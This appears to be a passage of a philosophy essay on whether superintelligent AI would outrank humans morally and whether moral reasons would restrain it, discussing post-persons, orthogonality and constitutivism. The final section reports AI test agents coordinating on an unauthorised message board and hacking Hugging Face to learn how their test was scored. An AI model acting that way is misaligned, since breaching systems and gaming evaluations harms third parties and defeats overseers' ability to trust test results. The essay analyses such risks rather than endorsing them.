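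Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, writes that Kantian ethics has "struggled terribly" to include animals among the beings we can owe something to. Korsgaard tries to include them by revising Kant's theory while remaining a Kantian. She argues that he conflates two meanings of "end in itself": a being whose good gives everyone a reason to act, and a being that can take part in making moral laws. An animal can be the first without being the second. Laws often protect people who had no part in making them, such as foreigners and children. If only men could vote and they passed a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone, a woman could still appeal to that law against a man who tried to silence her.

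Korsgaard thinks rational beings have reason to make laws that protect animals, because of what they value in themselves. People object to torture partly because it overrides their choices, but also because it causes them pain. When they treat their own comfort and survival as worth pursuing, they value something they share with other animals. An animal can experience what is good or bad for it and try to get it or avoid it, whereas a car's condition is good or bad only for its owner's purposes. Humans can demand protection because they can reason, but they want their comfort and survival protected as well as their capacity to reason.

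If ants have experiences, this argument covers them, and the builder owes them something directly. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, considers the moral claims of animals much more extensive than most people do. The revision takes nothing away from humans, but it makes Kant's theory harder to apply. If every ant had a dignity that nothing could outweigh, hardly anyone could rightly plough a field, let alone build a dam. Giving ants a weaker claim than humans would avoid this, but then moral standing would come in degrees, and a superintelligence could ask why humans should rank highest.

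Korsgaard resists ranking humans and animals in this way. In her 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that nothing is important unless it is important *to* some creature. An ant's life is important to the ant, if anything is, and a human's life is important to the human, but there is no further standpoint from which one of them is simply more important. Bernard Williams makes a similar point about importance to the universe, though he uses it to defend loyalty to humans and Korsgaard uses it to defend animals. If she is right, a superintelligence couldn't claim to be more important than us either. But the claim that no creature is simply more important doesn't tell people how to decide when they may plough a field or build a dam.

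## Whether superior reasoners could have a higher status or shut us out

Rawls and Kant both give full standing to everyone who meets a certain minimum. Someone can accept this and still ask whether there is a second, higher minimum that a superintelligence would meet and humans would not. Philosophers use the term *post-person* for a hypothetical being whose capacities would give it a higher moral status than persons have. Most of the debate concerns humans enhanced by drugs, genetic changes or implants, but the arguments apply to any being that reasons much better than we do.

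A more practical worry is that even if superior reasoners had only the same status as us, they might run the world in ways too complicated for us to take part in.

### A second threshold

Powell writes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that Allen Buchanan was the first to examine systematically whether enhancement could raise a being's moral status. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being passes it if it can take part in mutual accountability, which means giving others reasons for what it does and responding to theirs. How well it does this does not affect its status. He therefore expects that improving someone's practical reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He also finds it hard to imagine what a higher threshold would require, though he allows that this could be a failure of imagination.

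In 2012 the philosopher David DeGrazia answered by describing beings who might pass one. In his story, genetic modification has by 2145 produced a separate population who typically learn ten or twelve languages, have prodigious memories, and easily notice how their upbringing and surroundings influence their thinking. They are impartial whenever morality requires it and judge as well under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they consider it a psychological disorder. They don't despise ordinary people, because they regard such contempt as another group prejudice, but they see us as "haphazard moral agents". Some of them conclude that they may sacrifice us whenever this does enough good, which is how many people now think about animals.

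DeGrazia's argument is roughly as follows.

1. Dogs are slightly accountable for what they do. A well-trained dog comes when someone calls it and doesn't bite friends of the family.
2. Humans are vastly more accountable than dogs, and on respect-based views this gives humans a higher status.
3. The enhanced people are vastly more accountable than humans.
4. So they have about as good a case for ranking above humans as humans have for ranking above dogs.

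DeGrazia thinks that either both rankings are justified or neither is, and he is inclined to reject both, so he doesn't claim that the enhanced people would rank above us.

Buchanan replied that dogs aren't even slightly accountable for reasons. A dog can learn not to bite, but nobody can discuss with it whether a bite was justified. The capacity to respond to reasons changes how others may treat a being. They have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, they may coerce it only under certain conditions, and they can hold it responsible. Buchanan doesn't see how having more of this capacity could change anything of comparable importance. He thinks the enhanced people would be more admirable than we are but would have the same status. He also objects that if every increase in accountability raises status, there are indefinitely many ranks, including ranks among ordinary people. If only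 some increases do, DeGrazia has to say where the next threshold is, and he hasn't.

Buchanan's argument depends on accountability being a difference in kind, with no further such difference above it. For DeGrazia's to work, dogs and people must differ only in degree, and an equally large gap higher up the scale must matter just as much. That assumption about equal gaps was also a problem for graded views, and it is no better supported here. Even if accountability develops gradually, as it seems to in children, having more of it need not produce a second change in status, just as an expert in contract law is no freer than anyone else to break a lease.

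In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a reply to his commentators, DeGrazia sets aside his doubts about the dogs and objects that it is "somewhat arbitrary" to base full status on accountability alone. He thinks awareness of oneself over time, agency and symbolic thought are no less plausible as a basis, and they come in degrees. This objection is better than the one about dogs, but it mainly makes the border between persons and animals harder to draw and doesn't locate another border above us.

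### Statuses that nobody could describe

Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that moral statuses above personhood probably exist, and that we should expect to be unable to describe them. This would explain why nobody can identify one.

Agar begins with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement changes status. Beyond a *weak* one, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones could. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class can differ a good deal in ability and still belong to it equally, but a student who improves enough moves up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans could be equals and a superintelligence could still have a higher status. The distinction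 shows that such a status is compatible with human equality as we observe it, but gives no reason to think that the status exists.

Another obstacle is that many people consider persons inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Agar follows McMahan, who thinks inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Suppose it is right to kill one innocent person to save a million others, but not to save a thousand. A post-person could then be a being it would be wrong to kill even to save a million persons.

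Agar expects the higher ranks to be indescribable because cognitive capacities define them. Someone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, however haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic. Anyone who understands the proof should be able to write out its main steps, given paper and time.

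That seems too strong as a general rule. A researcher with a poor ear can define perfect pitch, test for it, and explain what musicians use it for. Buchanan asks for a similar account of what the extra capacity would make possible and why that would matter morally. A person might be able to give one without having the capacity.

Agar then argues by induction. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. He thinks practical reasoning can improve without limit, as mathematics can, whereas a person could in principle know everything about English. Since three statuses fall within the small range of minds we know, it would be surprising if there were no higher ones in the vast range above us. He compares this to the argument that there is probably life on other planets, and considers his own argument stronger because it starts from three cases rather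 than one.

Each step from rocks to sheep to persons, however, adds a new kind of capacity rather than more of an existing one. Sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons, if they rank above sheep, do so because they can answer for their actions. The pattern therefore suggests that another new kind of capacity might bring another status, but not that a great deal more practical reasoning would. Another critic, Michael Hauskeller, regards talk of moral status mostly as shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. We can't hurt a rock because it can't feel, and saying that it has "zero status" adds nothing. If Hauskeller is right, Agar is extrapolating from a list of labels, and we can't learn from that list whether another relevant capacity exists.

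Agar also proposes that we defer to cognitively superior beings on these questions, provided they are sincere, as students of mathematics defer to better mathematicians. His example is that 0.999..., with the nines repeating for ever, equals 1. This still seems absurd to him, but he accepts it because people with better mathematical judgement do. But he can also prove it. If *x* = 0.999..., then 10*x* = 9.999..., and subtracting the first from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Students defer to mathematicians partly because they can check so many mathematical claims in this way. If a superintelligence told us it ranked above us for reasons we could never follow, we would have to trust it without being able to check, and it would be a party to the dispute.

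### Whether a superior being's arrival would demote us

Agar thinks post-persons would be bad for ordinary people even if they never treated us worse than we deserved. He uses the term "supreme opportunities" for cases in which sacrificing someone would bring a large benefit rather than just avert a disaster. Many people think it is permissible to kill a rhesus monkey in a medical experiment to help humans, but people don't think it is permissible to kill a human for that purpose, however useful the results. Post-persons with diseases might find us ideal experimental subjects, since we would be their closest relatives.

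Whether post-persons would be entitled to use us depends on what protects us now, and Agar considers two answers. One is that we are protected because we are capable of practical reasoning, in which case we would still be protected after post-persons arrived. The other is that we are protected because nobody else involved has a higher status, in which case their arrival would end that protection. These answers correspond to the own-capacities and distance readings of the gap premise. Agar favours the second, relational answer, again by induction. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the benefit of humans, so it generally seems permissible to sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status.

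These examples fit both answers, because a carrot would have no claims even if there were no rabbits. A better test is a case involving only beings of the same lower status. Suppose vets infect a few captive monkeys to develop a vaccine for a much larger wild population. Only monkeys stand to gain or lose, so no one affected has a higher status. If Agar's relational answer were right, this experiment should be as wrong as infecting humans to protect humans. Few people who accept experiments on monkeys would agree. They seem to think monkeys have weaker protection because of what they are like, and by that reasoning humans would keep their protection if superior reasoners appeared.

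Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than Agar by claiming that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to ranking post-persons higher. He pictures status as a line from 0 to 1, with rocks at 0, sentient animals in between and ordinary persons at 1. Many defenders of respect hold that nothing can rank above full status. Terrill argues that when post-persons appear, they must therefore take the top place and ordinary people must drop to partial status, because full status comes from sophisticated cognitive capacities and ours would be rudimentary beside theirs.

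One might object that Terrill has defined post-persons as beings with a higher status, so his conclusion follows from the definition. He answers in a footnote that respect-based views are committed to the higher ranking on principle, because they value the capacities that post-persons have more of. But Buchanan values the capacity to respond to reasons without thinking that more of it deserves more respect, and Terrill needs an argument that this is inconsistent. He compares failing to respect post-persons' worth to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she couldn't do arithmetic. That would insult her and misjudge her ability, but people can recognize her ability without giving her interests extra protection.

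Terrill also uses "rudimentary" in two senses. His main example of a rudimentary capacity is sentience, which people share with mice. Human reasoning might look crude beside a superintelligence's, but it would still be more than mere sentience. He quotes another philosopher's summary of the Kantian position, on which people can lose dignity only by losing personhood, and they would still be persons after post-persons arrived. To conclude that their status would fall, Terrill has to assume that status depends on one's place in a ranking, which respect-based views don't obviously need to accept.

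Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but criticizes Agar's prediction about how we would fare. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, observes that monkeys are probably worse off for sharing a planet with humans, but that humans often mistreat monkeys. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, so the fair comparison is with a world in which humans did to monkeys only what morality allowed. Monkeys might do quite well in that world, particularly if morality required humans to compensate them for any harm.

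Douglas adds that a loss to ordinary people wouldn't settle whether creating post-persons was wrong. He asks the reader to imagine deciding, like a god, whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that enhancement needn't make the overall distribution of immunity to harm any worse. Neither argument removes the loss to the animals, and if a superintelligence did outrank us, the value of its life could likewise justify a loss to us that was never compensated.

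### One status for every sentient being

DeGrazia himself tentatively prefers to drop levels of moral status. His Interests Model, which is close to Singer's equal consideration of interests, gives every sentient being the same status, so a superintelligence could not outrank us, and we could not outrank a dog.

DeGrazia tests the model on cases that seem to require a ranking. Four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink, drowning them all, unless one goes overboard. Nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog. DeGrazia thinks this is right, but he explains it by how much each has to lose, not by rank. Parents of small children may kill rats that bring dangerous diseases into the house if they can't remove the rats safely, because the rats are a threat. The capacity to make one's own decisions is also relevant. It is a serious matter to overrule a competent adult for her own good, but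 not to drag a dog to the vet. DeGrazia points out that the same difference exists between adults and young children, and nobody infers that children have a lower status.

People who accepted the Interests Model would have to treat animals very differently. If animals have a lower status, people can defend routinely sacrificing rats in promising experiments, or raising animals humanely and killing them for food when other food is available. Under the Interests Model, a preference for the taste of meat would seldom outweigh an animal's interest in staying alive. DeGrazia accepts that we should harm animals far less and stop regarding them mainly as resources. He thinks it is still an open question whether the model can account for everything people find different about persons.

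Douglas has warned that adopting the model to protect humans from superior beings might fail, because enhanced beings could still have stronger claims than ours, much like Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. A hospital might be right to refuse us basic treatment so that it could give them sophisticated treatment. He also points out that preferring a theory on which nobody outranks us is the kind of self-serving bias that DeGrazia wants to avoid. People who disliked the idea of animal equality could have rejected it for the same sort of reason, and neither preference is evidence about moral status.

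DeGrazia's remaining claim is that anyone who ranks persons above animals must accept that some beings could rank above persons. Buchanan's reply is a good one if accountability is a difference in kind, but it isn't available to someone who thinks people outrank animals merely because they are cleverer.

### Peers, votes and justifications

Schwitzgebel considers an AI system that resembles humans in every morally relevant respect but vastly exceeds them in at least one. He asks whether humans should yield to it, as we would rescue a baby before a dog in a house fire, or whether everyone past the last threshold of moral status belongs to "a community of peers", however superhuman some of them are. He also asks whether we ought to give up our right to equal representation in government. He doesn't answer these questions. The one about government doesn't depend on the one about moral status,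 because equals can have unequal political powers. A superintelligence could propose to govern alone without claiming to matter more than humans.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults set up political arrangements much too complex for young children and for some adults with cognitive disabilities, and legally bar children from voting. Most people think adults have a right to do this. Douglas reports the worry that beings who could coordinate in far more sophisticated ways might have the same right to replace our arrangements with theirs, even if we could then play no effective part. We would then be liable to a harm that nobody may now impose on us.

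Children are an imperfect comparison because they grow up and get the vote, and because they never ran the institutions that exclude them, whereas humans would lose control of institutions they built. Adults also can't easily run a separate government for children, but superior beings might well be able to leave human institutions in charge of human affairs. Excluding disabled adults is itself controversial, and the 2006 United Nations convention on disability rights requires governments to guarantee disabled people political rights on an equal basis with others.

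It would also help to specify what humans would lose. It might be their vote, their ability to follow the reasons for what happens to them, or their claim to justification. Only the loss of that claim would put us in the position of the ants, where others could do things to us without needing a reason that took us into account.

Being unable to vote doesn't remove a person's claim to justification. A tourist can't vote in the country she visits, but the police there still need a good reason to arrest her. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that greater expertise doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know much better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. So if humans have a claim to justification, a superintelligence would need to justify taking away their vote, for example by showing that human voters would cause disasters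 that nobody could prevent by gentler means.

A person who can't follow the reasons doesn't lose the claim either. A surgeon who operates for his own amusement wrongs a patient who doesn't understand the statistics behind her treatment, and even one who is unconscious. Scanlon's test is whether a person could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, and that question can have an answer even if she never works it out. An ant's case is different, at least on views like Buchanan's, because an ant can't follow *any* reasons. A human who failed to understand a superintelligence's economic policy could still make promises, demand explanations and answer for what she did.

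People who have no vote and can't understand the reasons for how they are treated may still have a claim to treatment that others can justify. Newborn babies can't vote or understand reasons, but most people think that others must be able to justify how they treat babies. Philosophers disagree about why, as the discussion of Rawls showed, so the example is better evidence for this conclusion than for any theory behind it.

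The losses are connected in practice, though. Someone who can't vote has fewer ways to demand an explanation, and someone who can't follow explanations can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. Humans might still have a valid claim to justification but no way of knowing whether anyone was meeting it.

### Reasons that humans can't grasp

With enough help, people could follow most of the reasons they can't follow now. But some reasons might remain beyond humans however patiently someone explained them, as the rules of chess are beyond a dog.

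The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are any such reasons. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, he thinks that once a mind can create and criticize explanations without limit, a superior mind can differ from it only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with notebooks and computers. He regards the belief that part of the world is permanently beyond human explanation as a kind of appeal to the supernatural.

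The step from computing to understanding is the doubtful one. A clerk with enough paper could carry out by hand every instruction in a program that discusses Chinese poetry but, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, wouldn't thereby understand Chinese. So even if a human could in principle simulate a superintelligence, that wouldn't show that the human could understand what it was thinking. Deutsch has other reasons for his claim, mainly the success of human explanations in fields remote from anything our ancestors needed to know. But he also says that nobody yet understands how people create explanations, which makes it hard to be sure that the ability has no limits.

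Even if Deutsch is right in principle, limits on speed, memory and attention could keep humans from following a superintelligence's reasoning. In 2016 three computer scientists published a computer-generated proof that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour must satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Each step is simple, but a person reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need roughly 250,000 years to read them all. A superintelligence's reason for closing a city might similarly consist of easily understood forecasts about millions of people, too many for anyone to read.

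Attention is a separate limit, because people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, according to a common estimate in psychology. They get round this by inventing concepts that bundle many items together, such as insolvency in accounting. Deutsch could fairly point out that science has progressed this way for centuries. Nobody knows whether every reason can be bundled into pieces small enough for a human mind.

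People might instead check a few parts of a long justification at random. If a fraction *f* of its steps is flawed and someone checks *k* of them, the chance of missing every flaw is about

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of an argument's steps are flawed, 300 random checks will miss all the flaws only about 5% of the time. If just one step in a million is flawed, 300 checks will miss it 99.97% of the time, and one false step can be enough to make a bad argument look good. Computer scientists can rewrite formal proofs so that any error spreads through the whole text and a few random checks will probably catch it. But political justifications aren't formal proofs, and somebody has to decide whether their premises are true and fair.

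Even so, humans could often judge the moral part of such a justification. Suppose a superintelligence says that it must flood a valley to prevent a famine. The forecast may be far too complex for us to follow, but we can understand that some people would lose their homes so that many others could eat, and we can say whether preventing the famine would justify the flooding if the forecast were true. We would have to trust the system mainly on the facts, and we could ask rival systems, or human experts with simpler tools, to check its factual claims for mistakes.

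Agar holds that anyone who understood what makes a being a post-person would qualify as one, even if they were slow and made mistakes. If Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything, then humans already have the capacity to meet every standard of this kind, and no purely cognitive status can be higher than theirs. Agar would have to reply that humans can't understand some reasons. He might be right, but then a superintelligence could tell us that it ranked higher but couldn't show us, and we would have to decide whether to believe it.

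## Whether a superintelligence would act on the respect it owed

If Kant was right, a superintelligence that flooded an inhabited valley would wrong everyone who lived there, but it might flood the valley anyway. Many slave traders heard good arguments that they were wronging the people they sold, and went on selling them. A theory of moral status describes what the machine owes us. It supports the prediction that the machine would refrain from wronging us only with an extra premise, roughly that recognising a moral reason moves any rational agent to act on it.

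Philosophers call this premise *internalism*, because it makes the motive part of the moral judgement itself. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that it needs company. There also have to be moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, and a sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to discover them. He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts that they all hold. (Korsgaard would put the condition about moral truths differently, since she derives moral requirements from what people commit themselves to when they choose, but she still needs those requirements to bind every agent.)

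Even the Tall Order wouldn't keep humans safe unless the moral truths also favoured our survival. Let *p*₁ be the probability that there are such truths, *p*₂ that a superintelligence would discover them, *p*₃ that it would then act on them, and *p*₄ that they protect humans, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The probability that morality alone would restrain the machine is then

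*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If each of these four steps has a probability of 0.8, a number invented for illustration, the probability that all four hold is about 0.41. Someone fairly confident of each step should therefore still think the whole chain is more likely to fail than hold. A superintelligence might still spare us for reasons other than our moral status, such as the goals its designers gave it.

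### Kant and Hume on what moves an agent

If a woman said that she had a conclusive reason to keep a promise and could easily keep it, but felt no inclination at all to do so, most people would suspect that she didn't mean it or that something was wrong with her. Kantians explain this by saying that deciding what one ought to do is a way of working out what to do, so it normally ends in an intention, just as weighing evidence normally ends in a belief. Exhaustion or depression can prevent the intention from forming, but on their view that is a failure of reason, and a better reasoner would fail in this way less often.

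In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would follow for machines if a fully rational being is also fully moral and rationality grows with intelligence. Machines that kept improving their own intelligence would become morally better, and would presumably treat us well. But they might also reject the values their makers gave them because they found those values irrational. Chalmers saw two ways the argument could fail. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality, or Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, in which case a machine could be brilliant without being rational in Kant's sense. He leaned toward Hume's view, though he wasn't certain.

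Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone. A belief can redirect a desire, as when someone who wants gin learns that the glass in front of her contains petrol and no longer wants to drink from it, but this happens only because she never wanted petrol. In the same way, learning that people live in the valley changes a builder's plans only if he already cares about people or fears prison. Humeans explain why the woman with the promise seems odd by saying that nearly everyone wants to do what is right, so judging that something is right nearly always motivates them. We have no guarantee that a machine would have this desire.

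The Humean account also fits a kind of moral knowledge that machines could easily have, which is knowledge of what humans judge to be right and wrong. An atheist scholar may know the Jewish dietary laws better than most people who keep them and still not follow them. A superintelligence might likewise predict human moral verdicts perfectly and be unmoved by them. A Kantian can reply that such a machine hasn't recognised a moral reason and only knows what humans count as one. That reply protects internalism from the example but makes internalism less useful for prediction, because a machine that recognised moral reasons could write the same excellent essays on ethics as one that didn't.

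### Why Hume needn't be right

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that Hume's view would support the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, but argues that the claim could be true even if Hume was wrong. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning. A machine could likewise be superb at planning and not care about human deaths.

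He then describes three ways a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal even if some moral beliefs motivate those who hold them. It might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those moral beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

The possibility of overriding desires shows how much work internalism has to do. Let *m* be the strength of the motive that comes with recognising a moral reason and *d* the strength of the desire for the dam. Many internalists claim only that *m* is greater than zero. But the machine refrains only when

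*m* > *d*.

Kant thought moral reasons outrank all others, so he would call a machine with a larger *d* irrational. Bostrom can accept this, since a machine that is irrational in Kant's sense but good at engineering will still build the dam.

His argument is only about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people treat such minds as likely because they are possible, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Chalmers likewise thought it possible to build a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning, but he did not think it obvious that all AI systems would be like that, or that human minds are.

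Häggström explains why a superintelligence that starts with a poor goal might not change it. A machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible might ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge this by the number of paperclips, and since switching to ecosystems would mean fewer of them, it would keep its goal. An even more powerful machine could change its mind by threatening to destroy every paperclip it could find and offering a huge number in return for its conversion, but it would then be converting for the sake of paperclips. Häggström admits some circularity, because the argument assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal like this, which is what a Kantian would dispute.

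Bostrom lists several other cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, including to get others, such as humans, to trust it in agreements. An agent that loses deals because nobody trusts it could make keeping its word a final goal. If it let others verify the change, it would then be a constrained maximizer, in Gauthier's sense, that others could trust. But this benefits the agent only while it has partners worth dealing with.

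### Reasons that might count against us

Kantians usually assume that a machine moved by the right reasons would be good for humans. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, questions this. It describes beings as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a worm, and argues that only some could be reliably friendly. To benefit us reliably, a being would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and experiences that can hurt. Such a being would be a rational agent, and if Kantians are right, the values of rational agents converge as they learn more.

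The essay suggests that, because every rational agent wants knowledge, a superintelligence might try to understand why the universe exists and discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed its goals. But humans might be irrelevant to that God. A machine designed to be friendly might then realise "that we do not matter at all" and reluctantly set us aside. A cruder machine, unable to reflect in this way, would have kept its original goals, so trying to build friendly machines could leave us worse off than not trying.

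Friendliness probably doesn't require understanding a creature from the inside. A good vet can keep a snake healthy without knowing what it is like to be one. Kant would also reject the essay's ending, because he thought reason shows that persons are ends in themselves, so a machine that concluded otherwise would be mistaken. But the essay's argument depends only on the weaker idea that reason can settle what is worth wanting. Anyone who relies on that idea for protection has to consider that reason might settle the question against us.

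Häggström gives a less mystical version, taken from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a machine that discovered this and acted on it would rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Conitzer asks his readers whether they would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards, if that turned out to be the right thing to do.

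The table shows how the two questions combine.

| | Recognising a moral reason moves the machine | Recognising a moral reason doesn't move it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth protects humans | It refrains from harming us | It may wrong us and know that it does |
| Moral truth doesn't protect humans | It may set us aside even if its designers made it friendly | What it does depends on the goals it has |

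The arguments for human standing in Rawls, Scanlon and Kant bear on whether a superintelligence would owe humans respect. They don't bear on whether it would act on that respect, except for Kant's and Korsgaard's attempts to show that anyone who acts at all is already committed to morality.

### Asking why one should be an agent

Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value all rational beings. Her argument is a form of *constitutivism*, the attempt to derive what agents ought to do from what it is to be an agent. If it succeeds, the resulting obligations apply to every agent.

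Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that constitutivism makes agency look like chess. Someone who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing, so every player has a reason, as a player, to make good moves. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates the objection with a player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing a rook may be the correct move, but that doesn't tell her what to do, because she also needs a reason to be playing at all. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim constitutivists say all agents have. Told that it therefore isn't an agent, the shmagent replies that it is happy as it is and asks why it should become one.

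Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency is unlike chess. A person can quit a chess game and do something else, but she can't quit agency this way, because choosing to do something else is itself an exercise of agency. She can also ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but asking whether agency is worthwhile means asking for reasons, which only agents do. A shmagent that sincerely asks this question is therefore already exercising agency, and one that only utters the words has not raised an objection.

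Enoch's fallback is that someone unable to leave the game of agency could still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero replies that half-hearted chess players are pretending to play. Since people pretend deliberately and for reasons, anyone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, since people escape it every night by falling asleep. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He prefers to say that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. An agent can sensibly ask whether to suspend its agency, for instance by having a general anaesthetic, and the norms of agency can settle that, but there is no further question for a non-agent to ask. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency”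 Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be one.

These are fairly good replies to Enoch, because a critic who demands a reason does seem to be relying on reasons. But they are much less help to the people in the valley. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be completely indifferent to the standards of agency, and says only that such beings can't raise a philosophical challenge. A superintelligence of this kind could build the dam without ever asking why it should be an agent.

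Ferrero adds that an indifferent being would resemble an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. That is reasonable for parrots and people in comas. But a machine's training may be the sort of circumstance he has in mind, since engineers can use an enormous record of what agents have said and done, and reward the machine for producing more of the same.

Even if a machine counted as an agent, that might not commit it to much. Ferrero defends the general constitutivist strategy but leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive moral rules from it. If agency requires only taking effective means to one's ends, or acting in ways one can make sense of, a superintelligence could meet the requirement perfectly while flooding the valley. Constitutivism would predict restraint only if agency required respect for others and the machine were an agent in that demanding sense.

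### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk relies on a confusion about intelligence.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine needs *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. The claim about goals holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A being with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans sometimes do.

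Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect the machine to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, or by killing everyone. But they don't expect it to realise that killing everyone is bad, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a program that thinks only about the board is harmless, and that one that can think beyond the board should also be able to question its goal.

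Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A cleverer mind, for example, is less likely than a stupid one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when it makes no difference to the number of wins, and a superintelligence will see that. Müller and Cannon surely meant "bad" in some other sense, an objection Häggström anticipates. He says the machine might well agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and then ask why it should care. He thinks only the Tall Order could give it a reason, so the disagreement about intelligence depends on the one between Kant and Hume.

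There is also a reason for the seemingly arbitrary line between reasoning about means and questioning ends. A burglar planning a job may think beyond the lock to the alarm, the dog, the neighbours and the resale price of silver, because each of these thoughts helps him steal. Asking whether he ought to be a burglar won't help him get into the house. Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an army commander who sees that she should lose a battle to win the war. But she is still serving the fixed goal of victory, so the example shows only that someone can think very flexibly about means without doubting their ends.

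Müller and Cannon consider a repair similar to Häggström's, in which a machine has moral insight but no motive to act on it. They accept that this is possible but say its supporters would have to argue for it. Häggström answers that risk is a matter of probability, so people who warn of a risk need only a serious chance that the Tall Order is false, not proof. That seems right about the risk, but it also means neither side has shown what a superintelligence would do.

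Häggström passes on a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong to picture a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals while the machine reflects. If Bostrom is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere, whereas on the Tall Order they always settle at the same point. But there might instead be a moderate number of points where they could settle, some good for humans and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good one.

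### The attack on Hugging Face

Müller and Cannon accept that a system with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they apparently wanted to understand how the test was scored.

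This fits the causal argument. The agents' goal didn't include Hugging Face's interests, the company's systems held something useful for that goal, and the agents were able to get in. They didn't need to think of the company's staff as inferior to have a reason to attack. An agent that cared only about its test would have had the same reason to attack a company run by beings much smarter than itself.

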